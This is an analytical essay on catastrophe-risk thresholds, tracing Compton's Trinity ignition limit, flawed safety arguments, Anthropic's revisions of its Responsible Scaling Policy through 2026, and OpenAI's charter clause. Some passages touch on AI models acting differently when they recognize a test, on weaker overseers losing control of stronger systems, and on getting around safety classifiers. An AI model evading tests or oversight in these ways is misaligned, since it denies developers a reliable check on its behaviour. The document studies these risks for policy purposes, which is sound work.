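Compton's limit comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who reported a conversation with him. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. According to Buck, Compton would not proceed if calculations proved that the chance of vaporizing the Earth was more than about three in one million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Other accounts, including a note that Horgan added to the Bethe interview, give the limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. That figure is probably a copying error, since Buck's own text has three in one million.

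The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945. A three-in-a-million chance of killing all of them amounts to

2,300,000,000 × 0.000003 = 6,900 expected deaths.

At one in three million, the figure would be about 770. These are averages, since ignition would have killed either no one or everyone, and they count only people alive at the time. The Second World War killed roughly 27,000 people a day, so by this measure a risk averaging 6,900 deaths was worth taking if the bomb shortened the war by about six hours (leaving aside the people the bomb itself would kill). Counting people not yet born makes the expected loss far larger. If the Earth could support another 10<sup>16</sup> people, an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the risk that averages 6,900 deaths would average 30 billion lives lost.

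Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, uses existing radiation rules as a guide to how much risk society accepts. He finds that a catastrophe risk would have to be no more than about 10<sup>−15</sup> a year to be consistent with those rules, even if future generations were given no weight. Compton's limit for a single test was three billion times higher.

Compton's figure probably did not come from a calculation. Kent points out that LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe and nothing from which to derive one. Bethe wrote in 1976 that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was not a matter of probabilities. Nautilus adds that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word, which casts doubt on how much of the interview took place. Kent infers that Compton probably did give the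 figure, because he lived for three years after the article appeared and, as far as Kent knows, never corrected it, even though it portrayed him as gambling with the human race. When Kent asked Bethe about the number in 2000, through an intermediary, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Bethe had also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. Probably, then, Compton did name a figure, but no one had calculated whether the bomb met it.

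Buck's version also has Compton stopping the work only if someone proved that the risk was too high. The memoir gives a much stricter rule, that nobody should ever build the bombs unless the calculations firmly showed that they could not explode the air or the sea. Given Bethe's and Konopinski's results, the test was allowed under both rules. If the calculations had been inconclusive, the project could have continued under the rule in Buck's version but would have had to end under the memoir's.

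Kent recommends agreeing on acceptable risks well before any experiment, in debates that include experts with no stake in it. The wartime check did poorly by that standard. Teller, who helped write the reassuring report, was also the leading advocate of a more powerful bomb. In March 1946, before an underwater test, the physicist Percy Bridgman warned that an outsider would see only a very weak argument for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe, and that the public might turn against science if it learned how thin the evidence was.

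### When the safety argument is wrong

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb released 15 megatons, roughly two to four times what its designers expected. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the prediction as 4 to 8 megatons, and *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) gives it as 5. The designers understood the underlying physics, but their model of the explosion ignored the contribution of lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

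Ord and colleagues use the case to show that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is right. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose the report puts that risk at one in a billion, one such argument in a thousand contains a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe when the argument is flawed is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a risk of one in a million, so the true risk is about a thousand times the reported one. A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, based on retractions from biomedical journals, that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be withdrawn if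 every journal faced the same scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never withdrawn.

The same arithmetic shows that whether the risk fell below Compton's limit depended partly on how likely the wartime argument was to be flawed. If a sound argument meant no risk and a flawed one meant a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, then a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw would put the total risk at one in a million, a third of the limit. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a flaw would raise it to ten in a million, more than three times the limit. Nobody at Los Alamos is known to have estimated either the chance of a flaw or the chance of disaster given one.

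Further arguments can reduce this remaining risk if they do not share the same weak points, and the ignition case had such arguments. An error of Castle Bravo's size in the fusion rate would have eliminated the minimum safety factor of 1.6, but the air would still have been far too cold to burn. The physicists had also set the rate so high that any error was likely to be on the safe side. They could still have overlooked a process altogether, and Wiescher told Advanced Science News in *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024) that they did overlook at least one, in which neutrons from the bombs turned nitrogen in the air into long-lived radioactive carbon. This reaction did not threaten the planet, but it involved nitrogen, the element they had studied.

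Later physicists made a more serious mistake. Before the Brookhaven laboratory on Long Island started a new particle collider, experts argued that it could not destroy the Earth, partly because natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Moon or the stars. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however unlikely that was. They repaired the argument, and the estimated risk remained tiny. But experts had missed the flaw in an argument about whether the Earth would be destroyed, even though their field is much better understood than AI.

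### After the German threat had passed

The scientists had accepted the bomb's dangers mainly because they feared that Germany would build one first. In Buck's account, Compton weighed the risk of ignition against slavery under the Nazis. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no serious bomb program, and Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left the project for that reason. Almost no one else did. Rotblat later wrote that the most common reason colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity. They said they wanted to see whether the theory was right and would debate the bomb's use after the test.

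In May 1945, Germany surrendered about nine hours before the team rehearsed the test by exploding 100 tons of TNT. The team kept preparing for the real test. Carr writes that the deadline was now diplomatic, because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, wanted Truman to know whether the bomb worked. When a storm threatened to bring radioactive fallout down on nearby communities, the team delayed the test by about an hour and a half.

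The project still had a reason to continue because the United States was at war with Japan, and the physicists now thought ignition too unlikely to affect the decision. But nobody had promised in 1942 to reconsider the work if the German threat disappeared, and in 1944 only individuals like Rotblat reconsidered it. AI developers who justify their work as a way to stay ahead of a less careful rival are in a similar position unless they say in advance what they would do if the rival stopped.

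### How far the comparison carries

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) recommends treating the bomb's history as an account of someone else's journey through a nearby country, not as a map. He notes that AI is not primarily a weapon and that companies may develop it without a world war to drive them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) goes further, arguing that the differences outweigh the similarities because AI development is spread over dozens of companies and countries. In 1945, one government could have halted the only project close to a bomb.

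*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Tegmark and three co-authors, borrows from Compton's calculation, using the term "Compton constant" for the probability that a race to superintelligence ends with humans losing control. Tegmark puts it at about 90 percent. His estimate assumes that developers race, that they rely on weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, and that results from games between language models carry over to superintelligence. In those games, the overseer generally won less often the weaker it was relative to the system it oversaw.

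No physical law supports the 90 percent figure, and those assumptions may fail. If they have an even chance of holding, and the risk is only 10 percent when they do not, the total falls to 50 percent, which is still far above anything Compton contemplated. The total can fall below three in a million only if Tegmark's argument has less than one chance in 300,000 of being right. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough expert judgments in such cases because doing nothing is also a choice. It adds that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large trials to rely on either.

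Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares Trinity with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's technical report judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, but added that fully characterizing these risks would take further research. Häggström finds this eerily similar to the last sentence of LA-602 and observes that both projects went ahead anyway. However, Konopinski and his colleagues wrote that sentence a year after the Trinity test, not before it. If anything, this makes OpenAI look worse, because it published its caveat with the product. But GPT-4 was too weak to take over anything, and scientific reports routinely call for further research.

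His point about repetition is stronger. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from continued AI development as a whole. Häggström warns that the risks would add up if developers applied that limit to each new model separately. At 2 percent per release, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 releases. Nitrogen obeys the same laws in every nuclear explosion, so a test that did not ignite the air was good evidence that the next one of the same size would not either. Each new AI model, however, may have abilities and aims that its predecessors lacked.

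The most important difference is that established physics could answer the nuclear question. The physicists knew that ignition depended on the balance between energy gained and energy lost, and theory put limits on both. Nitrogen nuclei cannot fuse more often than they collide, and the masses of the nuclei determine how much energy each fusion can release. The physicists could therefore reach a definite answer by assuming the worst case, before anyone had measured the fusion rate. Researchers at Oak Ridge could later measure that rate safely, a few nuclei at a time.

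Alignment researchers have no comparable theory. No known law limits how far a model's aims can depart from what its developers intended, so the only worst case researchers can assume is the catastrophe itself. They can run small experiments, but they don't know which results will hold for much more capable systems. A model may also change its behavior when it recognizes a test, whereas nitrogen fuses at the same rate whether or not anyone is measuring it. Because neither danger nor safety can be proved, Buck's version of Compton's rule would let work on superintelligence continue, while the memoir's version would stop it.

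## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

No theory can yet prove an AI system safe or dangerous, so a developer that promises to halt needs a trigger it can measure. In September 2023 Anthropic chose its models' capabilities as the trigger. Its Responsible Scaling Policy listed dangerous capabilities, required matching safeguards, and committed the company to pause if a model gained a capability before the safeguards were ready. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund describe it as the first policy of its kind and count 11 companies that have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause in February 2026. Less than nine months later, it announced that it had met the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research.

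### The original commitment

The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for instance, the policy required filters against misuse and stronger security against theft. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had done so because it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

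A commitment of this form requires a pause only if a model has reached the threshold and the safeguards are missing. A company can avoid the pause by finishing the safeguards in time, concluding that its model is still below the threshold, or rewriting the policy. Anthropic did all three between 2023 and 2026.

The first version was meant to catch a dangerous capability before a model acquired it. Anthropic had to repeat its tests every three months and keep a sixfold buffer, measured in the scale of training, between a tested model and the threshold. Anthropic fell short in small ways. It disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left standard techniques for drawing out a model's best performance out of some tests, and not designed the tests in one area to establish the buffer. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, allowed six months between rounds and dropped the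 fixed buffer, on the grounds that nobody could yet predict capabilities so precisely. That was probably true, but the buffer would also have made the trigger fire early.

Anthropic publicly promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had "implemented safety and security measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund take this to imply that Anthropic would pause both development and deployment whenever it believed the risks were too high. Anthropic restated the commitment when it announced version 2.0.

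Both versions also had an exception, which Williams and Freund call the escape clause. In 2023 it let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as one in which "a clearly bad actor is scaling in so reckless a manner" that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and in which AI would help with the defense. Version 2.0 extended the exception to any case in which another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of the thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its safeguards too, though it promised to press the US government to regulate. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces the new wording, which was in a footnote to the rule on policy changes.

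A careless competitor is far more common than a malicious one about to destroy the world. Suppose five rivals are near a threshold and each has an 80 percent chance of adopting equivalent safeguards. If their choices are independent, the chance that all five do so is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33 percent. That leaves about a 67 percent chance that at least one does not, which would allow Anthropic to invoke the clause. From October 2024, the promise to pause was therefore firm only if nearly all of Anthropic's rivals were careful too.

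### The biological weapons threshold

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025. The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic also added access controls, rewards for outsiders who found ways around the classifiers, and better security for the model.

In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that a biological attack was more likely to come from one of many ordinary users who got past the filters than from one of the few employees able to steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made the change just before it had to meet the standard.

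Anthropic never established that its models had crossed the threshold. The models passed most of the tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and such studies were too slow to keep up with new models. Anthropic called this uncertain position the "zone of ambiguity".

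Anthropic installed the ASL-3 safeguards anyway, as a precaution. In effect, it required proof of safety, although its written policy tied the safeguards to whether a model had a certain capability. Anthropic reports that it implemented ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost. The episode shows that an if-then commitment can make a company build safeguards it might otherwise have postponed, but not whether Anthropic would have stopped training if the classifiers had failed.

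Ambiguity did more damage to the policy's other purpose, which was to persuade governments and competitors to act. Anthropic had hoped that each threshold would provide evidence for this. Asking an entire industry to take precautions on a suspicion is much harder than taking them at one company, and Anthropic concedes that its own uncertainty made its case weak.

### What changed in February 2026

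On February 24, 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer contained the general promise to pause. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new version and called the move away from an implied unilateral pause its biggest change. Karnofsky's 2024 paper on if-then commitments had argued for promises like the one Anthropic removed.

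Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally", and they differ greatly from its own plans for AI that automates research. For such AI, the recommendations include a strong argument that models have no dangerous goals, and probably security at RAND's Level 4, a standard meant to stop states from stealing a model. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security projects and closer monitoring of its internal work, but no guarantee that these will make such AI safe.

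Two kinds of document partly replaced the promise to pause. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall risk from Anthropic's models and explains whether their benefits justify it. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the same risk anyway. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development. Anthropic grades its own progress on these goals and says they are not hard commitments.

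Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

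Neither promise applies if Anthropic is in a close race with at least one careless competitor, a situation it considers likely enough to prepare for. Both promises also require good evidence about what other companies are doing, and much of that work is secret. Anthropic has therefore not promised to delay when it is unsure about its rivals.

The revision also replaced a threshold that Anthropic was finding it hard to show its models had not reached. Under version 2.2, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned aims. On February 10, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below this level, but said this was becoming harder to establish and took more subjective judgment than it liked. It published a report on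 the model's capacity for sabotage as a substitute. Two weeks later, version 3.0 set a higher threshold and dropped the commitment to an affirmative case.

### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues that if it paused while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real, but answer that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act. They say a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the model's release will attract much less attention. They also think that Anthropic's argument commits it to campaigning harder for regulation than it has. Competition does not explain why the unilateral promises are so modest. Anthropic could, for instance, have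 guaranteed minimum spending on its safety goals or required the board to approve each model above a certain level.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's October prospectus, gives another reason for doubt. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes widely read commentary on AI, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The danger from careless competitors may be as real as Anthropic thinks. But a company whose revenue depends on keeping up would cite that danger whether or not it was real, so outsiders learn little from the argument.

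The second reason is that the thresholds proved more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. This explains why they failed to persuade others, but it is a weak reason by itself for dropping a pause, because in 2025 the company had dealt with ambiguity by assuming the worst. The reason is stronger when the necessary safeguards can't yet be built. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, the highest grade of security, against the most capable states, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. An unnecessary filter for biological weapons would deny some users some answers, but if assuming the worst about a later threshold required that grade of security, Anthropic would have to stop until it was built, perhaps because of a false alarm.

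People who wait for unambiguous evidence also risk being caught by surprise. An outside assessment in November 2026 found that research at Anthropic had sped up sharply. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that many experts were surprised, including one who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent that year. Mowshowitz argues that they should have expected the acceleration, because the laboratories' own statements and existing trends already pointed to it.

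The third reason is that when crossing a threshold triggers a pause or very expensive safeguards, a company that tests its own models has an incentive to find that they have not crossed it. Williams and Freund describe three choices Anthropic had: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. Using the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. Williams and Freund prefer dropping the promise openly. They first reacted negatively but became more favorable after closer study, mainly because they valued the openness of the Roadmap and the Risk Reports.

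Anthropic certainly had that incentive in February, when it was relying on subjective judgment to rule out the research threshold. Removing the pause is one remedy, since a company loses little by admitting that it has crossed a threshold if it doesn't have to pause as a result. Another would have been to keep the pause and let someone outside the company decide when it applied. Williams and Freund object that even the new system lets Anthropic set its own goals and grade its own work, and requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic replies that there are no well-established organizations to do such reviews. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could help create some by committing to use them.

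Their remaining worry is that other companies, many of which modeled their policies on Anthropic's, will treat the change as permission to weaken their own. Anthropic's 2023 policy had earlier encouraged others to adopt safety frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish such frameworks.

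### How fast is too fast

The research threshold in version 3.0 concerned a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic redefined it in April and again in July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, gives two ways to meet it. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has accelerated dramatically. The second test has several parts:

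- Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress in overall capabilities. It compares this with the rate it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- The automation of research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
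- If the trend continues, further acceleration must seem likely.

In the July revision, Anthropic also clarified that it would not count the threshold as met if AI contributed a great deal to progress but other sources declined enough that the overall pace stayed constant or slowed.

Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each normally contribute a factor of three a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still contributes only a factor of three, algorithms must contribute 81 ÷ 3 = 27, or 3<sup>3</sup>, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

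In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) assumes that researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so that the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor. Tripling the pace then takes 3<sup>2</sup> = 9 times the labor. Because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times, close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally report. The estimate is rough, but it implies that a company can reach this threshold only after AI has multiplied its researchers' work several times over.

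### The finding of November 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had been questioning Anthropic's evidence on acceleration for months. In May, METR (2026) found that the research section of the first Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because it relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. In the public version of the second report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

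METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed it.

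METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It published the results on November 5 and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The limit of two falls inside that interval, so the measurement alone could not establish whether Anthropic was above or below it.

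The result also depends on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9, and a figure of 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and sees no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, because publishing methods for accelerating AI research would defeat the purpose of a safety policy. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment, and Mowshowitz thinks Congress should demand the full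 report. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the public version alone that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

Anthropic announced the same conclusion four days after Cotra's article, in an amended filing for its sale of shares. It explained that it was relying on its overall pace of progress and its expectations of future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the filing changed. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it admitted that this had already happened.

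The words "or expect" let Anthropic act on a forecast without waiting for benchmarks that reflect research done months earlier. But the forecast is even harder to examine than METR's measurements, because the filing does not identify the future models, when they will arrive, or how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

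The finding does not trigger a halt. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue its security projects, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, systematically assess its models' alignment, and publish Risk Reports with outside review. It also planned to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its public reward programs combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached that goal for chemical and biological weapons on October 6, a month before the announcement. The policy does not require Anthropic to finish the other measures before it trains a more capable model.

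The two promises to delay probably do not apply either. They concern particular "highly capable" models, and the day before the announcement Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross the threshold. A future model might cross it, but Anthropic would then have to delay only if it had the required evidence about its competitors. It can still stop voluntarily, and since April it has said in its policy that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. In November it was still "evaluating the implications" of its finding. That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a waiting period between generations of models, but as a law for all leading laboratories.

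Version 2.2 would have required more of Anthropic. It treated dramatic acceleration as the higher of two research thresholds, so the company would have had to adopt matching safeguards, pause or use the escape clause. Anthropic has since reworded the threshold, so the finding might have been different under the old text. The possibility of a pause would also have given the company more reason to decide that a forecast was not enough.

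### Nine versions in three years

The policy's changelog makes it possible to follow each revision.

| Version | Effective date | Main effect on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Pause if safeguards lag, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Wider exception, for rivals without equivalent safeguards; no fixed testing buffer |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Two separate thresholds for AI research; no duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
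| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | No duty under ASL-3 to guard against sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | No general pause; two delays that depend on rivals; Risk Reports and a Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Explicit freedom to pause voluntarily; clearer research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Power for the Trust to request outside reviews and approve reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
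| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Research threshold applies only if overall progress speeds up; fewer employees see full Risk Reports |

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2, 2026, three weeks after announcing that it had met the threshold.

Some of these revisions made the policy stricter. Version 3.2 gave the Trust a role in outside review, which matters because Anthropic had kept the right to veto at least one such review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclose this right in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and add that Anthropic redacted nothing. Version 3.3 made one threshold harder to meet in one way and easier in another. A model now has to replace scarce expertise, not just give significant help, but the weapon need only be about as harmful as COVID-19, whereas the earlier text required far more damage. Williams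 and Freund also stress that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place when it adopted version 3.0.

As the table shows, Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built and loosened promises about the future before keeping them required a large sacrifice. Anthropic published a reason for each change, and several of the reasons are good. Specific rules written in 2023 did become outdated, and a company needs to be able to correct such rules. But outsiders could not rely on Anthropic to pause when doing so would require a large sacrifice, which was the case the promise was supposed to cover. Williams and Freund note that many people had understood the promise as binding, that Anthropic did not correct them, and that some have lost trust in its commitments. That loss of trust is the only clear penalty Anthropic has faced for withdrawing the promise.

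Anthropic can change the policy without the agreement of anyone outside the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Mowshowitz doubts the Trust would be much of an obstacle, because the founders and employees together can overrule it and its members seem to him better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety.

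A promise that can be revised still binds its maker for a while if changes that weaken it take effect only after a delay. If Anthropic's policy had required a year's notice, version 2.2 would have remained in force until February 24, 2027, and the company would have had to judge the November evidence under the old thresholds, with the pause and the escape clause still in place. Anthropic has instead loosened its notice rules. Version 2.0 required it to publish a new text before any change took effect, but since version 3.0 it has been allowed to publish the text on the same day.

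## OpenAI's charter clause and the Seoul commitments

While Anthropic revised its policy eight times, OpenAI did not change an older promise to step aside, which it made in its April 2018 charter. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) found the text unchanged since at least March 2019. The promise concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a lower bar than superintelligence. OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

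Under the clause, OpenAI would stop competing with the leading project and help it instead, so AI research would continue with one fewer competitor. The usual objection to stopping alone is that careless rivals then take the lead. The clause partly answers this objection, because OpenAI would step aside only for a developer it considered careful.

OpenAI kept almost every decision about the clause for itself. It did not define "value-aligned", "safety-conscious" or "close", and it named nobody else to judge them. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" only as an example of what a typical trigger "might be". It would settle the specifics in "case-by-case agreements", so even after deciding that a rival qualified, OpenAI would have to negotiate terms that the rival could refuse. It is also unclear whether "stop competing" means ending training, ending sales or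 both. Elsewhere in the charter, OpenAI says it must stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affects society.

OpenAI accepted a much more definite condition in its contract with Microsoft, where money was at stake, than in its charter. Under the contract, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison writes that the companies reportedly tied AGI to systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit, and later agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI never added a measurable test or an outside panel to the charter clause. The companies appear to have dropped the contract arrangement in April 2026.

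### The argument that OpenAI should already have stopped

In March 2026 a blogger argued that OpenAI had met the condition in its charter. According to the summary in daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, the blogger's reasons were that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had shortened his timeline for AGI to roughly two years and that OpenAI's best models ranked below those of Anthropic and Google on public leaderboards.

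These observations do not establish that the trigger had been met. Leaderboards compare the current performance of models, not how close each company is to AGI. And a forecast that somebody will build AGI within two years is weaker than a forecast that a particular rival will. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that someone builds AGI within two years, with a 30 percent chance that Anthropic is first, 25 percent for Google and 20 percent for OpenAI. No rival then has a better-than-even chance of being first. If "success" means building AGI within two years, whether first or not, several companies could pass 50 percent at once. If all of them had adopted OpenAI's clause, each might have to stop and assist another.

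OpenAI would also have to accept that the rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious, which a competitor has strong reason to doubt. Altman's later forecasts make the clause even less likely to apply. In August he told an interviewer that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics who monitor OpenAI's restructuring. That is well within two years, but a company that expects to build AGI first can conclude that no rival is about to beat it, so the clause applies only if OpenAI admits that a rival is ahead.

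On April 26, Altman (2026) published a new list of commitments, *Our principles*, which did not mention the clause or the idea of stepping aside. He acknowledged that OpenAI had become a much larger force in the world and promised openness about future changes to its principles. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) compares the list with the charter. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a wider shift from long-term safety toward the economic and political effects of AI today.

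OpenAI did not withdraw the charter. In September its website still had the full text, including the clause, and Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm that it was still committed to the clause and to explain how it would carry it out.

### What the California memorandum makes enforceable

OpenAI cannot freely take the charter down, because it promised California's Attorney General to publish it. In 2025 the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. State attorneys general supervise charities and could have objected. On October 27, California's agreed not to, on terms set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

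The memorandum requires the company to publish the charter, which it describes as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has a right to approve the company's actions in this area and can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

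The Attorney General would have a clear case if OpenAI deleted the charter, but making OpenAI obey the clause would be far harder. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that the clause does not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document. The charter had more weight under the old structure. The earlier operating agreement, quoted in *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, put the mission and the charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Even so, an attorney in the Delaware Attorney General's office, which negotiated similar terms, called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

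California's Attorney General could argue less directly that, because OpenAI put the clause under the heading "Long-term safety", deciding whether to step aside is a safety matter, on which directors may not weigh shareholders' losses. A court might not accept such a broad reading, and OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security". Even if the court agreed, the directors could reply that they had honestly judged no rival to be close enough or careful enough, and the clause's vague wording would support them. The memorandum therefore makes the clause hard to remove but does little to make OpenAI act on it.

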